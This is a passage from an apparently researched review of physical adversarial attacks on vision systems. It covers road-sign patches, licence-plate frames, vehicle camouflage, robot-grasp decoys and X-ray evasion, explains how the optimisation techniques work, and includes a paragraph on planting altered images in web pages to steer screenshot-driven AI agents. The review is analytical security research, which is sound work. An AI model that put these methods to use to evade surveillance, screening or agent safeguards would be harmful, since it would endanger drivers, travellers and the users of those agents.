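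*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, distinguishes attackers by their access, their knowledge of the model, their persistence and how close they can get. It warns that success rates measured under different assumptions about the attacker can't be compared directly. For example, a higher success rate against a robot in a laboratory than against a license-plate reader on a road would not show that the robot is in more danger.

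| What the camera sees | Who controls the view | Time in view | Who or what checks | Cost of one error | Can the attacker test first? | Range the pattern needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign, from a car | The road layout | Seconds | The driver, if there is one; lidar in some cars | A missed stop or needless braking | Yes, if the car is on sale | Narrow in angle, wide in distance |
| Another vehicle, from a car | Traffic | Seconds to minutes | The same | A collision | Yes, if the car is on sale | Narrow from behind, wide at junctions |
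| Number plate, from a fixed camera | The camera's owner | A moment | An officer, after an alert | A missed car or a wrongful stop | Only on similar software | Narrow |
| Pedestrian, from a fixed camera | The pedestrian's movements | Seconds to minutes | Guards, infrared or other cameras | A missed intruder | Rarely | Wide |
| Person followed by a drone | The drone, though the person can turn the pattern | Minutes | The operator | A captured or crashed drone | Yes, by buying the same drone | Narrow |
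| Military target, from the air | The observer | Hours or days | Radar, intercepted signals, analysts | A missed target or a wrong one | Rarely | Every heading, and often the sides |
| Object handled by a robot | The robot and chance | Seconds | Varies with the workplace | A wrong item, or an injury | If the model is public | Wide, at close range |
| Item in baggage X-ray | Chance, once the bag is packed | One scan | A screener | A weapon on board | Rarely | Wide |
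| Face at an access gate | The gate | Seconds | A guard, if there is one | Entry for the wrong person | Sometimes | Narrow |

### Where a narrow range is enough

As a car approaches a road sign, the distance changes much more than the viewing angle. If the sign faces the traffic and stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the camera sees it about 3 degrees off centre from 50 metres away, 17 degrees from 10 metres and 31 degrees from 5 metres. At 5 metres, the sign appears roughly ten times larger than it did at 50, and a flat print still shows 86% of its full width. An attacker who targets signs therefore needs a pattern that works at different scales, and gains almost nothing from making it work from the side or from behind.

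*PHANTOM* (2025) makes the narrow range of viewpoints part of the design. Its attack on connected cars borrows from anamorphic art, in which a picture looks right from only one position and distorted from everywhere else. Because it depends on viewpoint, the attack is nearly the opposite of the turtle, which keeps working when the viewpoint changes.

How much of another vehicle an attack must cover depends on which sides the camera can see. In a queue, a car's camera mostly sees the back of the vehicle in front, so a panel on the back of a bus would be in view. At a junction, it may see any side, so a pattern meant to hide the vehicle has to cover the whole body.

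Driver assistance is already widespread. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes by itself but requires the driver to keep watching. Tesla (2026) reported 1.48 million active subscriptions for the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.95 million a year earlier. By the third quarter there were 1.74 million, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. The total for all driver assistance is higher, since these figures cover only one product from one maker.

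Far fewer cars drive without a human to correct them, but their number is rising quickly. The robotaxi company Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of September 2026 (苏).

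A supervising driver is a good check on a missed stop sign, which a person can see from a distance, but a poorer check on sudden braking for an object that isn't there, since the car may have slowed before the driver understands why. Driverless cars lack this check, but they are also harder for an attacker to test on. An attacker can buy a Tesla but would have to test a pattern on a Waymo in traffic, in view of the car's cameras.

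Fixed plate readers photograph cars from an even narrower range of angles, because they capture only the back of each passing car and the camera's owner chooses its height and angle.

License plate readers are now common on US roads and freeways, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). An attacker can't change the camera's angle but can see where the camera is, and the plate always faces it in nearly the same way. Glare or a misaligned camera may also reduce accuracy, the US road-safety regulator told CBS News.

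Flock Safety, the largest US supplier of license plate readers, says it has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). The company describes its alerts as leads for investigators and tells officers to check the plate by eye before acting.

Officers don't always catch plate-reader errors in time. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) counted at least 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed plate readers led police to innocent people. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns before they noticed the mistake. The cameras caused about a third of the errors, and people caused the rest by entering wrong information or misunderstanding an alert. The institute, a law firm that represents residents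 suing two cities over these cameras, collected the cases from news reports and court records, so the count can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Flock's figure of fewer than nine errors per million alerts includes only reported errors. Both sources cover ordinary mistakes, not attacks, but a pattern that made one plate read as another could lead police to stop an innocent driver in the same way.

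A driver who only wants to keep their plate from being read faces no such check, because an unread plate produces no alert. The unread plate would not stand out either. According to the Institute for Justice, Flock claims to capture 93 of every 100 passing plates correctly and to make more than 20 billion readings a month, which implies more than a billion failures a month without any attacker. But police can also search for a car by its decals, bumper stickers and racks, according to a 2024 company presentation quoted in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026). An unusual pattern around a plate could become another feature to search for.

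Drones that follow people can fly anywhere, but their design narrows the range of angles from which an adversarial pattern has to work. The drone keeps the person in the centre of the picture and, as Xie and colleagues point out, usually stays close enough for the person to notice it and tip a patterned umbrella towards it. The pattern still has to work over a range of distances, because each success brings the drone closer. US police departments already use such drones to track people, and although an operator can step in, the drone follows the person by itself.

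Access gates that recognise faces have perhaps the narrowest range of viewpoints of all, because the person has to stand still and look at the camera. The exposed gates are unattended ones that open when the software finds a match. In October 2023 the US airport security agency had 2,054 identity-checking machines at 227 locations, but the machine it described displayed the traveller's identity document on a screen for an officer to compare with the traveller's face (TSA, 2023). A pattern that fools a neural network would not affect that comparison.

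### Where the camera may see any side

Pedestrians turn round, sit down and walk away from the camera, and patterns on their clothing fold as they move. A building may also have several cameras at different angles. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* therefore recommends that researchers report whether an attack persists over time, how it behaves across different sensors and whether anyone could plausibly wear or carry the object. Coloured ink that changes the visible image may not change the infrared one, because infrared cameras record heat.

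Military observers choose their own height and direction, and the target may not know when they are looking. From directly overhead, a vehicle's roof faces the camera whichever way the vehicle points, so a flat patch on the roof has to work under rotation but few other changes. At the longest distance in RAND's study, the camera views the vehicle from less than 2 degrees above horizontal, which would foreshorten a roof patch to under 4% of its length. The attacker would instead have to pattern every side of the vehicle that an aircraft might view.

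Armed forces publish much less about their systems than carmakers do, so it is hard to say how many of those systems would act on such an error. A US National Academies committee advising the Air Force judged in the chapter *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that attacks requiring free access to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems. But it noted that an attack built on a more accessible model may transfer, and that an enemy can use camouflage or deception to change what the sensor records without breaking into the system. The committee also found that the effect of adversarial attacks on people working with AI was not well understood, so it is unclear how much protection analysts provide by checking detections.

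Robots that pick things up come closest to the conditions the adversarial turtle was designed for. A bottle may be standing, lying down or half hidden behind a box, and a camera on the robot's wrist moves around it at close range. The attacker has to get the object into the workspace and cannot control how it lies after that, so the pattern needs to cover most of the surface. Depending on the job, an error may be a nuisance, such as picking the wrong can from a shelf, or dangerous, such as moving a blade towards a person. Each movement also gives the robot a new view of the object and another chance to correct an error.

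Printed surface patterns, the usual form of attack, have almost no effect on baggage X-ray systems because the image depends on what the items are made of and how thick they are. *X-Adv* (2023) used small 3D-printed metal objects, shaped to make a detector miss a prohibited item in the same bag. Its method also searched for the positions where these objects disrupted detection most, including in bags where other items heavily overlapped the prohibited one. A passenger can choose how to pack a bag, but if the contents shift or the bag enters the machine at a different angle, items that would have hidden the prohibited one may no longer cover it.

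Computed tomography (CT) scanners make this harder for the attacker because they reconstruct the bag in three dimensions, and operators can turn the image to see the contents from other sides (Defense Daily, *TSA Completes Deployment Of Initial Checkpoint CT Systems*). At some checkpoints, operators also get an ordinary photograph of each bin next to the scan, according to Community Impact's *New scanning technology planned for Dallas Fort Worth International Airport in 2026* (2025), which reports that TSA agreed to spend up to $1.3 billion on more than 1,000 new scanners. The older flat X-ray machines will still be around for a long time. *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), from the US airlines' trade association A4A, puts full deployment of CT in the 2049 financial year at current funding. The association was arguing for more money, but it attributes the date to TSA. These figures count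 scanners, but a scanner whose images go to a human screener is much less exposed than one where software alone clears the bag.

### Uploaded images, 3D models and screenshots

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that early printed attacks mattered because they did not require direct access to the data fed into a model. On a website that accepts pictures, an attacker already has nearly that access. A moderation filter or image search processes the pixels the attacker uploads, without a printer, lens or weather altering them first.

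An online image-recognition service usually changes an uploaded picture before classifying it. It may shrink the picture, crop it to a square and compress it again, and these steps can stop a fragile adversarial pattern from working. A tiny zoom had this effect on OpenAI's adversarial picture of a cat.

Suppose the service shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 500 by averaging. Each new pixel is the mean of a block of 8 by 8 old ones, 64 in all. If the attacker has moved each old pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ without regard to its neighbours, most of the changes cancel and the typical change that remains is

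$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{\epsilon}{8}$$

If all 64 pixels move in the same direction, the whole of $\epsilon$ survives shrinking, so patterns that withstand it are coarser. Coarse patterns also survive JPEG compression better, because JPEG stores the finest detail in each small block of the picture least accurately. Cropping poses a different problem because it moves the pattern within the frame or cuts part of it off.

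EOT handles all of this the same way it handles a moving camera, but with a much smaller distribution $T$. It needs a range of sizes, crop positions and compression levels. It doesn't need the object's rotation in space, because an uploaded photograph has already fixed the viewpoint, and it doesn't need lighting or printing errors either. If the service treats every file identically and the attacker knows how, $T$ contains a single transformation and no averaging is needed. An attacker who doesn't know the settings has to cover the likely ones, which is still far easier than covering every viewpoint of a 3D object.

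Viewpoint matters again when the upload is a 3D model. A shop or game platform may let visitors rotate an object on the screen, and a visitor may then run an image search on the current view. The attacker can't control which view that is, so the pattern has to work from every angle. The simulated test by Athalye and colleagues was almost the same, except that their camera stayed at nearly the same distance and a visitor can zoom. If a platform checks new models by rendering a few standard views, the attacker's task is much easier because the pattern only has to work from those views.

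Many AI agents that operate a computer take a screenshot, decide what to click and then take another. An attacker might place an altered picture in an advertisement or a product listing and wait for an agent to open the page. The screenshot comes straight from the computer's display, so the picture always appears flat and face-on. Its size varies with the screen and the browser's zoom. Its position on the page also varies, and scrolling may hide part of it. The rest of the page changes too, which may affect how a model that reads the whole screen reacts to the picture.

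An attacker usually can't see which model a stranger's agent runs, so they get one blind attempt, the condition *RedPhys* tests. But one picture can reach every agent that visits the page, and an agent with permission to buy things or send messages may act before anyone looks at the screen. An agent that asks for confirmation before each purchase is less exposed. The picture needs to be robust to viewpoint only if a camera is involved, for instance when someone photographs a poster or a laptop screen with a phone and asks an assistant what it shows.

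## Whether the effect holds across real distances, angles and light

Adversarial patterns still work in front of real cameras, but usually less often than in simulation. Part of the drop comes from the print and the camera, and part from views that the attacker's program never sampled. Most physical tests have spanned only a few metres or used model cars.

### What the printer and the camera change

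Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can. If an attacker's design uses a vivid green that prints as a dull one, the model receives a colour that wasn't tested when the design was optimised. Many researchers therefore add a non-printability score, which penalises colours far from those a printer can make. In *AdvScene*, changing the weight of this penalty from zero to five times its default made little difference to the distances and angles at which flat patches worked. Those tests used rendered images, so no printer altered the colours. They suggest that keeping to printable colours barely weakens the attack, but the penalty may still help when patches are printed.

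Shiny surfaces reflect the sun or a lamp as a bright spot, which slides over the object as the camera moves and hides the pattern under it. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing matte materials, as Liu and colleagues did with the film on their model car. Curvature is harder to avoid, because a print has to stretch over bumpers and around wheel arches, which moves parts of the pattern away from where the program placed them. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a full-size Audi and named this deformation and the lighting as causes of the gap between simulation and reality. They did not measure how much either contributed.

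The camera sets one exposure for the whole scene, so in strong sun several pale colours may all turn white. In dim light, sensor noise can hide small differences between dark colours. Compression then discards much of the finest detail, as it does with uploaded pictures.

An attacker can include many of these losses in EOT's simulated views, but changes in geometry seem to matter most. *AdvScene* compared patches optimised with different kinds of simulated change. Patches made without EOT failed at almost every view except the one they were made for. Adding only blur, noise and JPEG compression, or only a drop in camera resolution, barely helped. Patches optimised for changes in perspective, rotation, position and size did nearly as well across angles as those optimised for every kind of change, although the full set helped across distances. Lighting did not vary in these tests, so they don't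 measure its effect.

### How few pixels a pattern covers

The number of pixels $n$ that an object covers from side to side follows from its width $W$, its distance $Z$ and the camera's focal length $f$, measured in pixels:

$$n = \frac{fW}{Z}, \qquad f = \frac{N/2}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

$N$ is the width of the image in pixels and $\theta$ is the camera's horizontal field of view. A camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels. The table applies this to a stop sign 75 cm wide and to a patch 30 cm square, which covers about a fifth of the sign. Many detectors shrink the image before processing it, so the last column gives the patch's width in an image reduced to 640 pixels across.

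| Distance | Width of the sign | Width of the patch | Pixels in the whole patch | Patch width after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 125 pixels | 50 pixels | about 2,500 | 17 pixels |
| 30 m | 42 pixels | 17 pixels | about 280 | 6 pixels |
| 50 m | 25 pixels | 10 pixels | about 100 | 3 pixels |

At 50 metres each pixel covers 3 cm of the sign, so stripes narrower than that merge into an even tone. In the smaller image each pixel covers 9 cm, so a 30 cm patch has room for three stripes. A lens with a narrower view would capture finer stripes, but a sign would still cover 25 times as many pixels at 10 metres as at 50.

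A pattern over a whole vehicle covers a much larger area than the patch. The back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers about 3,000 pixels at 50 metres, more than the patch covers at 10 metres.

Because fine detail disappears with distance, attackers often penalise differences between neighbouring points of the pattern, which favours large, smooth shapes. When Liu and colleagues removed this penalty, success in simulation fell from 77–82% to 64–68%. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, removing it nearly doubled the number of plates the software read correctly. *AdvScene* found only a modest effect. The license plate researchers had just 240 training photographs and think the penalty also kept their pattern from depending on accidental details of those pictures.

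Motion blur, by contrast, is worst close up. Suppose a car drives at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) past a sign 3 metres to the side. The sign's speed across the image is $fXv/Z^2$, where $X$ is the sideways distance and $v$ the car's speed. With an exposure of a hundredth of a second, plausible at dusk, the sign smears over about 7 pixels at 10 metres but less than half a pixel at 50. So motion blur removes some fine detail at the close range where the camera could otherwise resolve it. *AdvScene* left motion blur out, and the license plate researchers photographed their car from fixed points on a grid.

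### From flat patches to whole surfaces

Flat patches also look narrower as the camera moves to the side, so researchers began to pattern entire vehicles. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) trace the method's development in *R-PGA*. Two early teams could not compute a gradient through the software that drew the car, so one trained a neural network to imitate the software and the other used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a pattern and keeps the best versions. Later teams used differentiable rendering instead, extended the pattern over the whole body, and added shadows, fog and changing light to the simulated views.

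An ordinary renderer represents a car as a mesh of small triangles. For each pixel it finds the triangle in front and looks up a colour on the surface pattern. The colour lookup is simple to trace backwards, as in the work on the turtle, but the choice of triangle is all or nothing. If an edge moves slightly, a nearby pixel either stays the same or switches completely, so the program gets no useful gradient there. The renderer that Liu and colleagues used replaces this hard choice with a smooth one, which in its simplest form is

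$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\sigma}}$$

Here $d$ is how far the pixel lies inside the triangle's edge (negative if outside), and $\sigma$ sets how soft the edge is. The weight $p$ is close to 1 well inside the triangle, 0.5 on the edge and close to 0 well outside. The renderer blends overlapping surfaces instead of showing only the nearest, and computes each colour as a weighted average of neighbouring points on the pattern. A small change in the pattern then always produces a small change in the picture, so the program can work out which parts of the car's surface to alter.

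Only the adversarial object needs a differentiable renderer. Lee and colleagues rendered the rest of the robot's workspace with a standard simulator, then pasted the separately rendered object into the scene at every step.

Most vehicle studies get their scenes from CARLA, an open driving simulator whose streets and light only approximate real ones. Lou and colleagues instead used Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs an object from photographs as a cloud of small, translucent, coloured blobs. Each blob can usually change colour with the viewing direction, which helps it copy reflections. But this also lets the optimiser give the car a different paint scheme for each camera view, which nobody could print. They avoided this by giving each blob one fixed base colour and separately calculating the light it reflects.

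### Model cars and full-size cars

Most physical tests of vehicle camouflage use model cars, which are cheap to cover and easy to photograph from all sides. These tests reproduce the geometry well, since a 1:24 model seen from 50 cm fills as much of the picture as a full-size car seen from 12 metres, but they don't reproduce sky reflections, haze or traffic.

In the table, average precision is a detection score like the one in RAND's radar test, but on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger fall means a stronger attack. For the success rates, an attack counts as successful if the model missed the car or reported it with low confidence.

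| Study | Object in the physical test | Views in the physical test | Result in simulation | Result in the physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1:18 model | Various angles and distances | 77% to 82% success | 66% to 73% success |
| Lou and colleagues | 1:24 model | All the way round at two camera heights, from 20 to 50 cm | Precision falls from 0.53 to 0.02 | Precision falls from 0.91 to 0.28 |
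| *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, as retested by Lou and colleagues | 1:24 model | The same | Precision falls from 0.53 to 0.15 | Precision falls from 0.91 to 0.56 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Full-size Audi | 150 positions, with six cameras | Precision falls from 0.62 to 0.19 | 42% to 64% success |

Liu and colleagues' attack lost about 10 percentage points between simulation and the model car, which they attribute mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the places where they photographed the car. Lou and colleagues' attack lost more. Their pattern cut the detector's score to 4% of its unpainted-car level in simulation, but only to 31% on the model car. This comparison is rough because the detector scored much lower on the unpainted car in simulation, where the views probably made detection harder by including fog, darkness and cameras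 directly overhead.

Their tests of older patterns give a better reason to distrust simulated results, because simulation wrongly predicted which of two patterns would work better. A pattern called DTA cut the detector's precision to 0.19 in simulation, but precision was still 0.83 on the model car. Another, ACTIVE, looked weaker in simulation, at 0.35, but cut precision to 0.33 on the model car, second only to the new pattern.

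Lou and colleagues took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern from 30 and 60 degrees above the horizontal. These angles match the view from a drone or a camera on a tall pole. A camera in another car, however, looks almost horizontally, and in simulations by Liu and colleagues, most earlier camouflage patterns lost much of their effect when viewed from the side at a low angle.

Some tests on small models are also very limited. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected camouflage onto 3D-printed cars 180 mm long and reports that the detector missed every one. The test used so few images that the researchers considered average precision unreliable, and the 100% success rate on the same images is no more reliable.

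Lyu and colleagues came closer to real driving conditions by attacking models that combine pictures from six cameras around a car into a single overhead map, a common design in self-driving research. Their program adjusted the target car's paint to make the map of a scene containing that car as similar as possible to the map of the same scene without it. The attack had almost no effect unless the program compared only the area around the target car, which fills about 3% of the map.

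The physical test used a purpose-built platform with six cameras to record the Audi in ordinary paint, in an older camouflage pattern and in the new one. With the new pattern, the model used to create it missed 50% of the cars it had found in ordinary paint, and three other models missed between 42% and 64%. The older pattern hid between 29% and 43%. The test didn't include a car wrapped in an ordinary bold pattern as a control, so some of these misses may come simply from unusual paint.

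The simulated and physical results use different measures, so the size of the loss from simulation to the physical world is unknown. Even before any attack, models trained on real photographs did so badly on CARLA's simulated images that Lyu and colleagues had to train them further on simulated scenes.

### What happens as the camera moves to the side

*AdvScene* measured how viewing angle affects flat patches by photographing them on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, about 305 times per object. Each patch was meant to make a classifier give one chosen wrong label. The researchers also tried to predict the results in two ways. The usual shortcut distorts the patch to fit the new angle and pastes it into a picture. Their own method reconstructs the scene with Gaussian splatting and attaches the patch to the object's surface before rendering it.

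| Distance | Angle | Success in real photographs | Predicted by pasting | Predicted from the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
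| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| All | All | 45% | 52% | 46% |

At close range, the real patches almost never worked when viewed from beyond 45 degrees, although tests with digitally pasted patches had predicted 60% success. Between 1 and 3 metres, the widest angles gave the highest success rate of all, which foreshortening alone can't explain. The seven objects may have been unevenly represented across the ranges.

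The researchers then used reconstructions to test many more views, 2,457 for each scene. They covered 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 with traffic signs filmed from Waymo cars. The success rate was usually highest near the view they had optimised the patch for and fell as the camera moved away. In the traffic scenes it fell faster in one direction than the other, because a car passes a sign on one side only. Larger patches worked more often but still failed from oblique angles.

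A solid object keeps more of its pattern in view than a flat patch does when seen from the side. Lee and colleagues compared the two in 500 simulated runs per setting, using the same optimisation for both, and found that the solid object's success rate fell more slowly as the viewing angle increased. An attack succeeded if the robot reached for the adversarial object instead of its real target. The two did about equally well when seen nearly face-on, at 78% for the solid object and 73% for the patch. The rates were 60% and 31% between 40 and 50 degrees, and 34% and 11% beyond 70 degrees.

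They then placed printed cubes and cylinders in front of a real robot with a camera on its wrist. They ran 30 trials for each combination of shape and setting, using five starting positions for the arm and six for the object.

| Setting | Shape | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can as the target | Cube | 72% | 60% |
| Soup can as the target | Cylinder | 76% | 73% |
| Cube as the target | Cube | 73% | 50% |
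| Cube as the target | Cylinder | 75% | 53% |

With 30 trials, a measured rate of 60% is consistent with a true rate of about 42% to 75%, so the differences between shapes could easily be due to chance. The drop of more than 20 points in the second setting is less likely to be due to chance, because it occurred with both shapes.

In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) used a projector to shine a faint pattern onto an otherwise unaltered object. They photographed each of five scenes from 20 directions they hadn't used to compute the pattern. Three classifiers gave a wrong label in 74.9% of cases, but gave the attackers' chosen label in only 32.0%. The camera positions they list for one scene, an envelope, were between 63 and 75 cm away and up to 57 degrees to the side.

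They also measured how much it helps to optimise for more views, using three new scenes.

| Views used to compute the pattern | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 69% | 21% |
| 9 | 79% | 29% |
| 12 | 83% | 39% |
| 18 | 91% | 51% |

Each step also made the projected colours slightly more noticeable. The gains had not levelled off at 18 views, so an attacker with more photographs might do better within this narrow range of distances. But the object must stay still, because even a small movement puts the light in the wrong place and can force the attacker to start again. Dark surfaces absorb too much of the light, and dense leaves hide one another from the camera, which spoils the reconstruction.

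### Longer distances and changing light

There is little evidence about distances beyond a few metres. In *AdvScene*'s photographs, flat patches succeeded less than half as often beyond 3 metres as they did face-on at closer range. The reconstructions overestimated the success rate beyond 3 metres, predicting 42% when the photographs showed 25%, so *AdvScene* bases its main conclusions on nearer views.

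Distance had the opposite effect on the simulated robot. The gripper went to the adversarial object in 62% of runs when it started 25 to 36 cm away, and in 97% when it started 69 to 80 cm away. A longer approach gives the object more time to steer the robot, and the camera gets closer to the object along the way. A roadside camera stays in place, so this result is weak evidence about patterns that must work from a distance.

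The license plate study tested distances closer to those of a system in use. The researchers printed a flat frame to fit around a car's plate and fool fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader whose parameters they had. They photographed the car every 5 feet (1.5 metres) out to 50 feet (15 metres), and up to 20 feet to either side. They also used a drone to photograph it in full sun from heights of 0.5 to 3.5 metres. The frame reduced correct readings by 49% across the physical tests, compared with 72.5% when the researchers added it digitally to photographs of the unaltered car. A second frame, designed to make the software read a different plate number chosen by the researchers, succeeded in 13.8% of the physical tests and 15.9% of the digital ones.

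The plate reader often failed at the longer distances even without a frame, so the researchers switched to a larger detector for part of the test. An unread plate at 15 metres is a success for the frame only if the software would otherwise have read it, so they reported the reduction in correct readings instead of counting every failure. In its tests of hiding attacks, *AdvScene* similarly subtracts the failures that occur without a patch.

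Light changed the frame's effect more than the angle did. In full sun, the frame cut correct readings by 60%, but with a camera flash at night it increased them by 35%. The plate is retroreflective (it sends light back towards its source), so the flash made the characters stand out. The researchers think the frame then helped the software locate the plate, because they had designed it to draw the detector to the whole area around the characters. Many fixed readers light the plate themselves at night, so the flash results may be more relevant to them than the sunlight results. However, these readers often use infrared, which the study did not test.

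Vehicle camouflage also depends on light. On the model car, the pattern from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* cut the detector's precision from 0.91 to 0.23 in normal light but only to 0.82 in low light. Lou and colleagues simulated different kinds of lighting for their own pattern, which cut precision to 0.18 in normal light and 0.36 in low light.

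The attack on the robot weakened less under constant dimmer or brighter light than under light that changed during movement. With the soup can as the target, Lee and colleagues found that success fell from 60–73% to 50–57% in dimmer or brighter light, and to 37% when a monitor changed the light while the arm was moving. A car would encounter similar changes when passing in and out of shadow or under street lamps.

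### What an average over angles can hide

A high average success rate can obscure angles at which an attack always fails. Suppose a camouflage pattern hides a car in 95% of pictures from most directions but never works within 10 degrees of a direct side view. The gaps on the two sides cover 40 degrees of the full circle, yet the average success rate is still 84%. A camera at a side road may see the car only from within one of these gaps, where the pattern never works, while a camera following the car would view it from outside them.

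Such gaps arise partly from the way attackers optimise. Raising success from 60% to 70% in an easy view improves the average as much as raising it from 0% to 10% in an equally common hard one, and is often easier. Liu and colleagues describe patterns that influenced the detector mainly through the front and rear of the vehicle, and little through the large side panels. They countered this by blanking out random pieces of the pattern during optimisation, so that the effect could not depend on one small area. Without this step, average success was 6 to 7 percentage points lower.

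Lou and colleagues changed the objective itself. If $L(c)$ is the attacker's loss in view $c$, which is high when the detector still finds the car, they minimise

$$J = \tau \log \sum_c \exp\!\left(\frac{L(c)}{\tau}\right)$$

instead of the plain average. The exponential gives extra weight to the views in which the attack is failing, and a smaller $\tau$ brings the result closer to the single worst view. With $\tau = 1$, the value they used, and four views with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, the hard view receives 69% of the weight in the next update. In a plain average it would receive 25%.

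This change reduced the average precision of six detectors from 0.097 to 0.068 in simulation, and plots by angle show fewer peaks where the detector recovers. But the method can only correct failures in views that the program samples, and its simulated light and surfaces may not produce the same weak spots as real ones. The results from the model car don't show whether the weak spots match, because Lou and colleagues report them as averages over all directions, both camera heights and all distances.

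The license plate study has a similar limitation. It found almost no relation between viewing angle and the plate reader's performance, with or without the frame. But each figure summarises the whole grid of positions, so a few positions where the frame reliably failed would barely change it. Two sets of results can even have similar averages but differ greatly for a particular view. In *AdvScene*, pasting came within 7 points of the photographs overall but was off by almost 60 for close, oblique views.

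## Whether a misread image changes what the system does

Even a pattern with no such gaps fools only the first of several programs that drive a car. The detector draws a box around each object in each frame. A tracker links the boxes across frames and estimates each object's speed and direction. Prediction software projects that movement a few seconds ahead, planning software chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. Any step after the detector can keep a wrong box from changing how the car drives, and some can prolong the error's effect.

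### How tracking absorbs a wrong detection

Detectors often make ordinary mistakes, so engineers design trackers to ignore brief ones. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe two thresholds for this. The tracker starts tracking an object only after the detector has found it in $H$ frames in a row, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in $R$ frames in a row. During shorter gaps, the tracker assumes that the object keeps moving as before. They cite settings of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

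With those settings, an attack must succeed in 60 frames in a row to hide an object the car is already tracking. If frames were independent, a pattern that works in 98% of them would succeed in all 60 only 30% of the time. A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) covers 27 metres in the two seconds those frames take. Making the car register an object that isn't there takes only six frames.

An error that gets past the tracker may still not change what the car does. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, points out that a collision or hard braking follows only under certain conditions, for example that the affected object is close to the car and interacting with it. If a parked van on the far side of a wide road seems to shift by half a metre, the car does not need to brake.

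### Five attacks on stop signs

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published hiding attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They combined three methods, including the one from *Seeing isn't Believing*, with four detectors to make five white-box attacks. All five used flat patterns on full-size printed signs.

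The researchers filmed each sign outdoors with a phone, from the position of a car in its lane, at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They divided this range into nine stretches and measured how often the detector found the sign in each. Then they drove a simulated car towards a simulated sign and randomly deleted the car's detections of it to match the measured rates. The simulated car also used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo (open-source driving software) and ordinary controllers. They made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

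The attacks fooled between 5.2% and 71.2% of frames, and the car never crossed the stop line.

The 71.2% figure overstates the pattern's effect. It is an unweighted average over the nine stretches, five of which lie beyond 20 metres, where the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign. Each of those five counted as a success for the pattern. Over the four nearer stretches, the average is 35%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

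The attacks also failed at the distances that determine whether the car stops. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, so for an attack to work, the tracker must have lost the sign before the car gets that close. But with the pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing*, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

Wang and colleagues then changed two things about how attackers use EOT. Earlier attacks had sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly, as if the car saw every size equally often. In fact the sign grows slowly in the image while it is far away and quickly once it is close. If the car moves at a steady speed $v$ towards a sign of width $L$, and its camera has focal length $f$ and takes $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames $F$ recorded for each pixel of growth, when the sign is $s$ pixels wide, is

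$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

The car therefore records twice as many frames while the sign grows from 30 to 60 pixels as it does while the sign grows from 60 to 120. Sampling sizes uniformly gives the 30-to-60 range half as many views as the 60-to-120 range, when it should have twice as many.

The second change was to ignore distances that don't affect the outcome. It makes no difference if the detector misses the sign when the car is already too close to stop, or when the sign is too far away to be detected anyway. Dropping those distances makes the optimisation easier. In a simulated comparison at 5 to 20 metres, a pattern optimised for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide fooled the detector in at most about 6% of frames, compared with 37% to 81% for one optimised for 30 to 100 pixels.

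The table shows how the two changes together affected three of the attacks. RP2 and FTE are the published methods. None of the original versions caused a violation at these speeds.

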